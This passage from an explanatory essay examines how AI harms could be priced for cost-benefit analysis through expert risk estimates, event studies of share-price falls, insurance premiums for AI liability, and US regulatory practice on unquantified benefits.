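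The definition of a catastrophe also affects the answers. An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Cybercrime is estimated to cost $500 billion a year, so a 4% increase sustained for five years would add $100 billion. An expert could reasonably give that a high probability without expecting anything like a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of experts' beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

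The problem gets worse as the imagined loss grows. Philosophers worry that someone can justify almost any demand by claiming a big enough disaster, however unlikely, and call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the experts' estimates.

Analysts also have to decide how to combine the estimates of experts who disagree. Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of the chatbot's $50 billion failure at 1 in 10,000 a year and the tenth puts it at 1 in 50. The median gives an expected loss of $5 million, while the mean gives about $105 million, 96% of which comes from the tenth expert's estimate. The chatbot's other harms are counted at $52 million and its benefits at $60 million, so it passes the cost-benefit test with the median and fails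 with the mean. The tenth expert may be an alarmist or the only one to have noticed a real danger, and the analyst has to choose between effectively ignoring that expert's estimate and letting it decide the outcome.

Analysts can test which experts to trust by also asking them about smaller failures, as Ord and colleagues recommend for risk models in general. If the tenth expert also expects a $10 million failure every two years on average, the probability of six years without one is only about 5%. Six such years would give the analyst a reason to put less weight on that expert's other estimates. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because an expert can be right about ordinary failures and still be wrong about a catastrophe that would happen in a completely different way.

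## What do share-price falls after AI failures measure?

Economists also look at how a company's share price reacts to news of a failure, because investors lose money if they misjudge its cost, whereas experts who estimate that cost rarely lose anything by being wrong. The reaction gives a monetary estimate within days, long before any court has ruled. But it estimates the failure's cost to the company's owners, who are seldom the people it harmed.

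### How an event study works

An event study is an estimate of what a piece of news did to a company's share price. A share that falls 3% on a day of bad news may have fallen partly because the whole market did. Researchers therefore calculate an abnormal return, the part of the share's return that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

AR = R − (α + βRm)

Here R is the share's return that day and Rm is the market's. The constant β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading data, often covering about a year. Suppose α is 0, β is 1.2 and the market falls 1%. The share should then fall 1.2%, so if it falls 3%, the abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%. For a company worth $100 billion, that is an abnormal loss of $1.8 billion.

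Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of days, commonly from the day before the news to the day after, because news can leak early and investors may need time to understand it. They then average the totals across many companies so that unrelated movements in each share's price tend to cancel out.

The fall includes everything investors expect the news to cost the company, such as fines, refunds and lost customers. Subtracting the known payments leaves an estimate of the damage to its reputation:

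reputational loss = fall in value − fines − compensation

If the $1.8 billion fall came with a $300 million fine and no compensation, the reputational loss would be $1.5 billion. Economists use "reputational loss" to mean the future profit a company loses because people stop dealing with it or demand better terms.

An event study captures only the part of the loss that investors did not expect. If they already thought a $1 billion failure had a 40% chance of happening, the company's market value had already fallen by $400 million, and the news would lower it by only another $600 million. This may matter for AI, because share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, according to work by Jiang and others cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026).

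### Share prices after AI failures

The broadest evidence on AI comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), which covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value, with larger percentage falls at small companies and after more recent failures. Value fell most after failures of accuracy, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

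That order probably reflects who pays the company more than who suffers. Customers may abandon a product that gives wrong answers, but a discriminatory hiring tool harms job applicants, who never bought it. An analyst who used these falls to price harm would give the least weight to privacy and fairness, where much of the harm is intangible. Timing could also explain part of the order, since a discrimination case may take years to reach court and its cost may be hard to foresee on the day of the news.

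*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal fall in share price, 21%, after AI incidents at five US financial companies. With only five companies, a single collapse could produce that average, as four falls of 5% and one of 85% would. Even if the falls were fairly similar, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from a fall of 46% to a rise of 4%. The five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without AI incidents, so some may already have been in trouble.

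The same study found that share prices in the rest of the financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days. In an industry worth $5 trillion, that would be $6.5 billion, which could easily exceed the loss at the company responsible. *When AI ethics fail and trigger negative spillovers on customer firms* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an event study, shows that a company's ethical failures with AI can also hurt the businesses that buy from it. Researchers who look only at the company at fault miss these losses. But adding them to that company's own loss can count some money twice if the customers later win compensation from it.

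Investors can also react to AI risks before anything has gone wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked at US companies outside the technology industry in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They sorted the companies by ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. The fifth with the lowest ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest gained about 1%. The difference came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially data privacy and security, and was larger for companies more exposed to AI.

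Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for the low-rated companies, but options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for bearing a tail risk. This is the closest share-price research comes to pricing an AI disaster in advance, but the price covers only shareholders' losses.

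Every company in the study shares one event date, so anything else that hurt low-rated companies in those two weeks would have produced the same result. Low-rated companies also did worse when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which makes a coincidence less likely. Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought low-rated shares and bet against high-rated ones would have gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024, or roughly 24% a year. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as a reward for bearing the risk. But if investors had demanded that much extra return, the shares should have fallen much further at the start, so part of the gain probably had another cause.

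### Testing the method on cyber incidents

Researchers have more data on cyber incidents, many of which expose personal information. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. On the day of the news, the average abnormal return was −0.15%. The companies were worth $206 billion on average, and multiplying the two figures gives the study's headline loss of $309 million.

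That multiplication works only if the percentage fall is unrelated to a company's size. Suppose a $400 billion company falls by 0.05% and a $12 billion company falls by 0.25%. Their average value is $206 billion and their average fall is 0.15%, as in the study, but their losses of $200 million and $30 million average $115 million. If small companies fall more after cyber-attacks, as Song and colleagues found they do after AI failures, the $309 million is too high.

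The average three-day fall of 0.30% is also tiny compared with the variation between companies. Individual abnormal returns ranged from −28% to +33%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of the sample size, 776, gives a standard error of 0.14 points, so the average is about 2.2 standard errors below zero. Researchers usually want this ratio, called a t-statistic, to be at least 2 in either direction before they treat a result as more than chance.

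Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found a larger fall but weaker evidence that it was real in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*. In their sample of 126 incidents at 48 companies, shares fell by 0.84% over three days. The t-statistic was −2.58 before they corrected it for two problems and −1.23 afterwards.

Share prices move more when there is news. If a share typically moves 1% on a quiet day and 3% on a day with news, a test based on quiet days will make an ordinary reaction to news look unusual. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much prices vary around the incidents themselves.

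The other problem is that companies' shares tend to move together even after researchers remove the effect of the market. A hundred technology companies caught in the same wave of selling do not provide a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The corrected statistic is

t = A√n / (s√(1 + (n − 1)r))

where A is the average abnormal return, after dividing each one by the share's usual volatility, and n is the number of companies. The spread of these scaled returns around the events is s, and r is the average correlation between companies. In the study r was only 0.012, but small correlations add up. With 100 companies, √(1 + 99 × 0.012) is about 1.5, so the t-statistic shrinks by a third, as if there had been only 46 independent companies.

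The correction for correlation may be too severe here, because it is best suited to events that happen on the same days, and these incidents were spread over almost nine years. But even without it, the t-statistic would be at most about 1.9 in absolute value, which is still below 2.

With the corrected statistics, the average effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 0.5%, so the result could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the loss is zero. The range includes the 0.30% fall that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found in a sample six times as large, so the two studies are compatible. Together they suggest that a typical cyber incident costs shareholders little, though the size of the loss is very uncertain.

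Maréchal and colleagues found a significant fall for data breaches, averaging 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss was only $105 million, so a few breaches at very large companies account for most of the total. They tested 11 types of incident. If those tests were independent, there would be a 69% chance of at least one result being significant by luck at the 10% level, the loosest standard used. The evidence for their 5.2% fall for healthcare companies is even weaker, because the fall was not statistically significant and became a 1.4% rise when they used another estimation method.

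### Harm that costs the owners nothing

Even a perfectly measured fall in the share price would include the victims' losses only where those losses also hurt the company financially. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested when that happens by studying 40 cases in which UK authorities punished companies for financial misconduct between 2001 and 2011. The authorities normally announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and its legal cost at the same time.

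| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine. But it came entirely from cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. When the victims were third parties, as with weak controls on money laundering, the fines were higher, but the shares rose slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Investors may have been relieved that the company had not cheated its customers.

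This makes sense for shareholders, because customers whom a bank has cheated can take their money elsewhere, while the victims of a drug gang that launders money through the bank have no business to withdraw. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a fall of nearly 2%, but the pattern persisted when Armour and colleagues added back cases they had excluded, which brought the number with third-party victims to 23. A VoxEU column on the study argues that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties.

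Pollution is a clearer example of harm to outsiders. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost significant market value after breaking environmental laws, but that the loss was about equal to their legal penalties. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and still no significant reputational penalty on average.

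For pollution, then, the fall in share price is little more than an estimate of the legal bill. If courts and regulators set that bill too low, the estimate is also too low, and combining the two does not correct the error.

AI harms fall on both customers and outsiders. A subscriber who notices a chatbot giving bad medical advice can cancel, which costs the owner money. But a waiter harmed because an employer followed the chatbot's advice has no subscription to cancel, and customers who never learn that they lost privacy have no reason to leave.

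Companies' disclosures to investors about AI show a similar division. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, using 24 types of risk. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democracy.

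Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's owner, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. In one, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had disclosed in its filings. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the risks. Half of the incidents had no matching disclosure when risks were divided into 24 types, 42% had none with seven broader types, and 26% had none even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. The evidence is also indirect, because filings reflect what companies think investors will care about, not how share prices move. Still, it is consistent with the finding from research on misconduct and pollution that harm spread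 across society rarely becomes a cost to the company.

### Falls larger than the harm

Share-price falls can also overstate harm, most obviously when a failure reveals a weak product. Suppose a chatbot gives a silly answer in a public demonstration. Nobody is hurt, but investors decide that a rival's model is better, and the owner's market value drops by $5 billion. The rival's value may rise by much of that amount. The owner's shareholders lose money, but a cost-benefit analysis also counts the rival's gain, so the overall loss may be close to zero.

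Fines and compensation cause a similar problem. They lower the company's value, but the money goes to the state or the victims. An analyst who adds the fall in the share price to the victims' losses will count any compensated loss twice.

Some investors may dislike news about AI. Keil, Martin and Schiereck examined 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* and found an average abnormal return of −0.176% over three days. These were ordinary announcements, not reports of failures, yet the fall was more than half as large as the three-day fall Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found for cyber-attacks. If investors first learn that a company relies on AI from news of a failure, part of the fall may be a reaction to that reliance rather than to the failure.

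Investors can overreact too. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more after a company's first cyber-attack than after later ones, and they attribute the difference to overreaction. But investors may also learn more from a first attack about how weak the company's security is, in which case a larger fall is reasonable.

A better test is whether the price recovers. In their study, the average loss grew from 0.15% on the day of the news to 0.39% over 11 days, then shrank to 0.19% over 21 days. The data can't distinguish this apparent partial recovery from noise, because longer windows include more unrelated news and the 21-day figure has a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points. In the UK misconduct cases, the fall had not reversed ten days later, which suggests that investors were responding to a lasting loss.

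### The chatbot's share price

Suppose the imaginary chatbot belongs to a company worth $100 billion, and a newspaper reveals all $102 million of the harm in its account. Even if investors expected the company to pay for all of that harm, the share price would fall by only about 0.1%. The share's ordinary daily movements might have a standard deviation of 2% after removing the effect of the market, so researchers would need about 1,500 similar cases before the average fall was twice its standard error.

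The harm would still be hard to see in the share price if it continued. If investors expected the company to pay $102 million every year and wanted a 10% annual return, the company's value would fall by $102 million ÷ 0.1, or about $1 billion. That is 1% of its value, or half of an ordinary day's movement. If they expected it to pay once, for only the $22 million in recorded money losses and deaths, the fall would be 0.02%.

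The percentage fall also depends on the value of the company that owns the chatbot. $102 million is 2% of the value of the $5 billion company imagined earlier, so the same harm to the same users would produce a percentage fall 20 times as large.

Chance could just as easily exaggerate the harm. A share this volatile falls by 2% or more on about one day in six for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If the newspaper published its story on such a day, an analyst who relied on the share price would put the cost at $2 billion or more, about 20 times the harm in the account.

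## What does an insurance premium leave out?

The imaginary chatbot's $102 million in harm would be too small to detect among the daily movements of its owner's share price. An insurance premium avoids that problem because it covers particular risks rather than a whole company. Insurers also set it before anything has gone wrong, and they lose money if they set it too low. But they base it on the claims they expect to pay, which may be a small part of the harm, and then add their own costs.

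### What a premium pays for

A premium has four main parts:

premium = expected covered claims + expenses + cost of capital + margin for ambiguity

Expected covered claims are an expected loss that includes only what the policy covers, up to the policy limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company buys a policy with a $25 million limit, and the insurer's best guess is that each year brings a 1-in-100 chance of a claim for the full amount. With invented figures for the other parts, the premium might be:

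| Part | Arithmetic | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected covered claims | 1/100 × $25 million | $250,000 |
| Expenses | Selling the policy and handling claims | $100,000 |
| Cost of capital | 6% × $5 million | $300,000 |
| Margin for ambiguity | Pricing the risk at 1 in 50 | $250,000 |
| **Premium** | | **$900,000** |

Expected claims make up only 28% of this premium. The insurer also needs capital for years when claims exceed premiums, and the investors who supply it want a higher return than they could get from a safe investment. The insurer adds a margin for ambiguity because the 1-in-100 figure is a guess. An insurer that thinks the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 may charge as if it were 1 in 50.

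Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a more detailed formula for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once. Insurers have few past AI claims, so the team would estimate probability by testing how often a system fails in normal use. It would estimate severity from existing claims and from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail. These tests could make the premium more accurate, but severity still means the cost to the insurer.

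The cost of capital depends on how losses are spread over time. A policy that pays $500,000 every other year has the same expected claims as one that pays $25 million once a century, but the insurer needs far more capital for the second. Selling many policies normally reduces the capital needed for each, because customers rarely all claim in the same year. That may not work for AI, since three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business use.

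Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why. Suppose a failure shared by all customers has a probability q and raises the average claim from a to b. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(b − a)²

It never falls to zero. If q is 1%, a is $10,000 and b is $1 million, the expected claim is $19,900 per policy, but the standard deviation of the average claim stays at about $98,500 even if the insurer sells a million policies.

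### From $102 million to $12 million

A liability insurer pays what the policyholder legally owes to other people. Suppose the chatbot's owner buys a policy with a $25 million annual limit, and families settle claims over deaths for an average of $5 million each.

| Harm over the year | Cost to society | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded money losses from bad advice | $2 million | $2 million |
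| Deaths | $20 million | $10 million |
| Lost privacy and autonomy | $30 million | $0 |
| Chance of a very large failure | $50 million | At most $25,000 |
| **Total** | **$102 million** | **About $12 million** |

The limit removes almost all of the tail risk. The very large failure adds at most $25 million ÷ 1,000 = $25,000 to expected claims, instead of $50 million. It adds only $13,000 if ordinary claims have already used up $12 million of the limit. Expected claims would be the same if the failure cost $500 billion instead of $50 billion.

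A higher limit would capture more of the loss, but the owner has little reason to buy one. If the company is worth $5 billion, its shareholders gain nothing from insuring the other $45 billion. They might not find an insurer willing to sell that much cover anyway. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones.

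The privacy line is zero because few users could sue over the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead author, acknowledges that insurance depends on liability law and so struggles with diffuse harms. Its example is the slow closure of American newsrooms. Social media algorithms, online advertising and other changes all contributed, so nobody can say whom to sue, and liability insurers have no reason to charge for the harm.

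Sometimes there is no outside premium to observe. Large companies often own a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. The price a parent pays its own subsidiary is weak evidence of what an independent insurer would charge.

### Exclusions, silent cover and AI policies

Many insurers already cover AI losses without having priced them. A law firm's liability policy may not mention AI, but the insurer could still have to pay if a lawyer relies on a citation that a chatbot made up. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Premiums for these policies may therefore include little or nothing for AI losses.

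Insurers have responded by adding exclusions, clauses that remove a type of loss from a policy's coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers including W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. By July, US regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings.

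When an insurer excludes a type of loss, the premium moves closer to what the insurer will pay but further from the total harm. The company or its victims bear the excluded losses, which the policy no longer prices.

Companies can buy some of this cover back through specialist policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products that offer AI cover. They include one from Armilla, which raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with a $50 million limit. Since 2018, Munich Re has instead backed the guarantees AI sellers give customers about how well a system will perform.

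The highest limit Trout and colleagues found in July 2026 was also $50 million. They say the largest business users will need 10 to 100 times as much, and believe insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. Several of them would benefit from such a market because they work for insurers or for AIUC. Even a $5 billion limit would cover only a tenth of the loss from the chatbot's very large failure.

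### Which AI losses insurers can cover

Leung and colleagues use six criteria to judge whether a risk is insurable. The table shows their ratings for false information from an AI system and for the failure of a model that many companies share.

| Criterion | False information | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate their probability and cost | Met | Partly met |
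| Customers' losses are independent of each other | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| Customers can afford a premium that insurers would accept | Met | Not met |
| Policyholders don't cause the loss deliberately | Met | Met |

An insurer's largest loss from false information is bounded partly because the contract limits claims. This makes the risk insurable but does not reduce the harm.

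Some intangible harms fail these criteria because they are not accidents. If the chatbot's owner decides to keep every conversation and use it for advertising, the owner knows in advance that all 10 million users will lose some privacy. An insurer has no uncertain event to cover, even though the harm may be greater than in many accidents.

The team compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public information up to May 2026. Insurers claimed to offer cover in 243 of the 1,430 combinations, were silent in 127 and excluded the threat in 91. In the other 969, they had no public position or the product was irrelevant to the threat. The 243 combinations with claimed cover were 53% of the 461 where the team could identify a position.

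That percentage is a poor guide to how much AI harm is insured. It counts combinations rather than money or customers, so a specialist policy with few buyers can count as much as an exclusion that any US insurer may adopt. The team included more than half of the 26 items because they offer AI cover. It also relied largely on marketing material, and describes its count of covered combinations as an upper bound because the contracts may cover less.

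The count of exclusions, by contrast, may be too low. For the Insurance Services Office's clauses, the team counted only the three threats that the public wording clearly excludes, but it says a broad reading could exclude many more. It recorded one of W. R. Berkley's exclusions as applying to 39 of the 55 threats.

Cover also has little to do with how often incidents occur. In a companion paper, the researchers matched the same threats to 3,054 incidents reported between 2024 and 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the records contained no cases of it. Only three covered the most common recent threat, deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate someone's face or voice. Insurers may prefer risks they can define and measure. But incident records tend to miss gradual harms, so the lack of drift incidents doesn't show that drift is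 harmless.

### A simulated insurance market

Because there are so few real claims, Xu and colleagues simulated a market for insuring AI agents. They invented 25,000 tasks for four types of customer, ranging from businesses whose agents could only read files to financial firms whose agents could move money. They compared ways of setting premiums.

Charging every customer the same price made the premium wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. Low-risk customers paid $17,000–$20,000 too much, while financial firms received a subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left, which raised the average risk of those who remained and forced the insurer to raise the price again, a process economists call adverse selection. When the insurer instead priced each task using the customer's circumstances and a record of the agent's actions, the average error fell to $569.

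Accurate estimates of risk did not keep the insurer solvent by themselves. It also had to charge for unusually bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claims + λ × average claims in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a small margin and λ sets the size of the charge for bad outcomes. In one worked example, an agent repairs and updates a company's database. The expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324, almost twice the expected loss.

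The simulation counted an insurer as solvent if one period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs.

| Charge for bad outcomes (λ) | Solvency under an earlier pricing method | Solvency with the charge | Tasks worth insuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% | 78.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% | 51.5% |

The higher charge protected the insurer much better, but it made cover too expensive for almost half of the tasks. With the best available safety controls, such as human review of risky actions, the share of tasks worth insuring rose from 51.5% to 67.5%.

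The direction of these results is more informative than their size, because the claims are synthetic and a real insurer could use its capital or reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to survive a bad period. The earlier pricing method is also a weak baseline. It would have charged only $3,732 for the database task, less than the expected loss, so an insurer using it would lose money on that kind of task even without any disasters.

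### Premiums far above the expected loss

The same charges can make a premium greatly overestimate harm. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects AI catastrophe cover with a limit of up to a few hundred million dollars to cost about 6–10% of that limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit.

At a premium of 6–10% of coverage, a $25 million policy covering only the chatbot's very large failure would cost $1.5–$2.5 million a year, or 60 to 100 times its expected claims of $25,000. Most of the premium would compensate the insurer for holding capital and for ambiguity about the risk. An analyst who mistook 6–10% for the probability of the failure would estimate its expected cost to society at $3–$5 billion a year instead of $50 million.

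A premium can also cover costs that aren't harms to society, such as legal fees for fighting weak claims or sales lost to a competitor.

However, a high premium may reflect the risk more accurately than the official estimate does. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear power that used premiums to infer that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate had been closer.

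Competition can push premiums down. Insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to gain customers and claims data. They can correct the price as claims come in, but only if losses are frequent.

### Can a crude premium reduce harm?

Even an inaccurate premium might make companies behave more safely. Supporters of "regulation by insurance" argue that insurers reduce harm by inspecting customers, refusing to cover reckless ones and offering discounts for safeguards. The danger is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage.

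Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can do this well for advanced AI. As Trout describes their argument, the record of cyber insurance shows how hard it would be to price the risk at a particular AI company. Insurers could still base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industries that use its products.

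Trout accepts that premiums would be crude but argues that they would still discourage some risky activity. If an insurer charges the chatbot's owner $1 a year for each user, the owner has a reason not to add users who bring in less than that in profit. But it has no reason to buy a safeguard that would halve the harm per user, because the premium would stay the same. Trout answers that insurers can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly what each is worth, as cyber insurers do when they make customers use more than a password to log in.

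Whether a crude premium is better than no insurance depends on what the company would otherwise pay. A rich company without insurance pays for the harm it is liable for, so a crude policy could make it less careful. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster escapes most of the cost, and a premium makes it pay something in advance. The case for crude premiums is therefore strongest for losses larger than the company's assets, which companies also have the least reason to insure voluntarily.

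For this reason, Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, without using captive insurers. For the chatbot's very large failure, that would raise expected claims from $25,000 to $2 million, which is still only 4% of the expected cost to society. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

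Some evidence suggests that insurers can reduce harm. Trout and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began pooling claims data after premiums rose in the 1970s. They used the data to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted these paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although other medical advances may explain part of the improvement.

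The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. In a survey of German businesses, losses from cybercrime rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies and by about 250% across the whole economy. But companies that buy insurance may already be more careful than others, and insurers turn away some of the least careful, so the survey can't show how much insurance itself reduced losses.

### Estimating disasters insurers have not seen

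Terrorism insurance shows how wrong premiums can be when insurers have not considered a scenario. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion in damage, of which insurers had covered $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The old price had been too low, but the new one may have been too high, since insurers had depleted their capital and had little idea how likely another attack was.

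The US government created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which it shares the largest losses with insurers. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks participating insurers to model a particular attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that the office choose an attack that uses AI, and Trout would require insurers of leading AI developers to search for new threats in a similar way.

The Covid-19 pandemic offers some support for this idea. Life insurers had models of pandemics and coped fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. Some of them thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise, so better modelling alone would not have prevented the losses.

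A scenario exercise can estimate the loss from a disaster even if nobody sells insurance for it. But it doesn't estimate the probability of the disaster, and a regulator could choose a vivid scenario that makes people overestimate the risk.

The number also depends on whose losses the insurers count. Trout collected estimates of what a cyber catastrophe would cost the United States. One from 2023 was $30 billion in insured losses from an event expected once in 250 years. Another from the same year was $1.1 trillion in losses to the whole economy over five years. The scenarios differ, so dividing one figure by the other would not give the insured share. But an exercise limited to insured losses would probably miss most of the harm. For the chatbot's very large failure, an insurer should report the full $50 billion as well as the $25 million it would have to pay.

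## Do harms without a number get ignored?

Courts, share prices and insurance premiums would each account for only part of the imaginary chatbot's $102 million in harm. A government deciding whether to regulate the chatbot could describe the rest in words, but it might give those descriptions less weight than the dollar figures. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from American pollution rules, because US agencies have been writing cost-benefit analyses for more than forty years.

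### What US agencies must do with unpriced effects

In 1981, Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. Bill Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with one that is still in force. The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version divides a rule's effects into three groups: those an agency can express in money, those it can count but not price, and those it can only describe.

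OMB tells agencies to express effects in money wherever possible. If they can't, they must judge how important the unpriced effects are. If the effects are important, agencies should do a break-even analysis to work out how large an effect would have to be to change the result. OMB also warns that a total with important effects missing can mislead, and says privacy protection may be too difficult to price with current methods.

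The Biden administration revised Circular A-4 in 2023. ExecutiveGov lists guidance on effects without a monetary value among the changes. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version.

Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that an agency that skips the analysis answers to the president, not to a judge. Many laws also require agencies to decide on other grounds. For example, when the Environmental Protection Agency sets national limits for common air pollutants, it must protect public health and may not consider cost. A missing number therefore can't directly change those limits, though it may still affect what officials propose and how they defend it.

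### How often the numbers are missing

Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 analyses that the EPA wrote for major rules between 2002 and 2015. She chose the EPA because people often consider it the agency most skilled at this work. Every analysis left several kinds of benefit out of the monetary total. In 36 of them (80%), the EPA described a missing benefit as important, significant or substantial, or said it might be.

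The EPA's most common specific reason, given in more than two-thirds of the analyses, was a lack of time, money or staff. Other reasons were gaps in the evidence about how dangerous a pollutant was or how many people had been exposed to it. Sinden found no case in which the EPA said that a benefit was too intangible to price. A wider study by Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner found a similar pattern in 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013. Agencies fully quantified the costs and benefits of two of the rules, and they called an effect unquantifiable in principle in only nine cases.

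Sinden's 80% measures how often something important was missing, but not how often it could have changed a decision. For 30 of the 45 rules, the priced benefits already exceeded the costs, so adding the missing ones could not have changed whether the rule passed, though it might have justified a stricter rule. In the other 15, the priced benefits fell short of the costs or might have done. The EPA called the missing benefits important in eight of those, or 18% of the whole sample, and did a break-even analysis for only three of the eight. The 80% also depends on how the EPA described the missing benefits, and an agency defending a rule has a reason to call its benefits significant.

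Pricing one effect can also hide the fact that others were left out. In two analyses of rules on mercury from power plants, the EPA priced only the loss of IQ in children whose mothers had eaten recreationally caught fish. From that loss it subtracted the tuition fees that families would have saved, since children with lower IQs spend fewer years in school. It left out heart disease and commercially caught fish, which cause much of the exposure. An outside study put the IQ benefits of reducing mercury at $194–288 million a year and the cardiovascular benefits at $3.3–4.9 billion, about 17 times as much.

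Most of the dollar benefits in the EPA's air-pollution analyses came from reducing fine particles (PM2.5). Of the 33 air-pollution analyses Sinden studied, 15 priced no other benefit, and in four more, particles made up at least 99% of the total. For 13 of the 15 rules aimed at toxic chemicals such as benzene and arsenic, the EPA put no price on reducing those chemicals. The apparent value of many rules therefore depended on the reduction in particles, a side effect that the EPA could price.

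### Cleaner air without a dollar value

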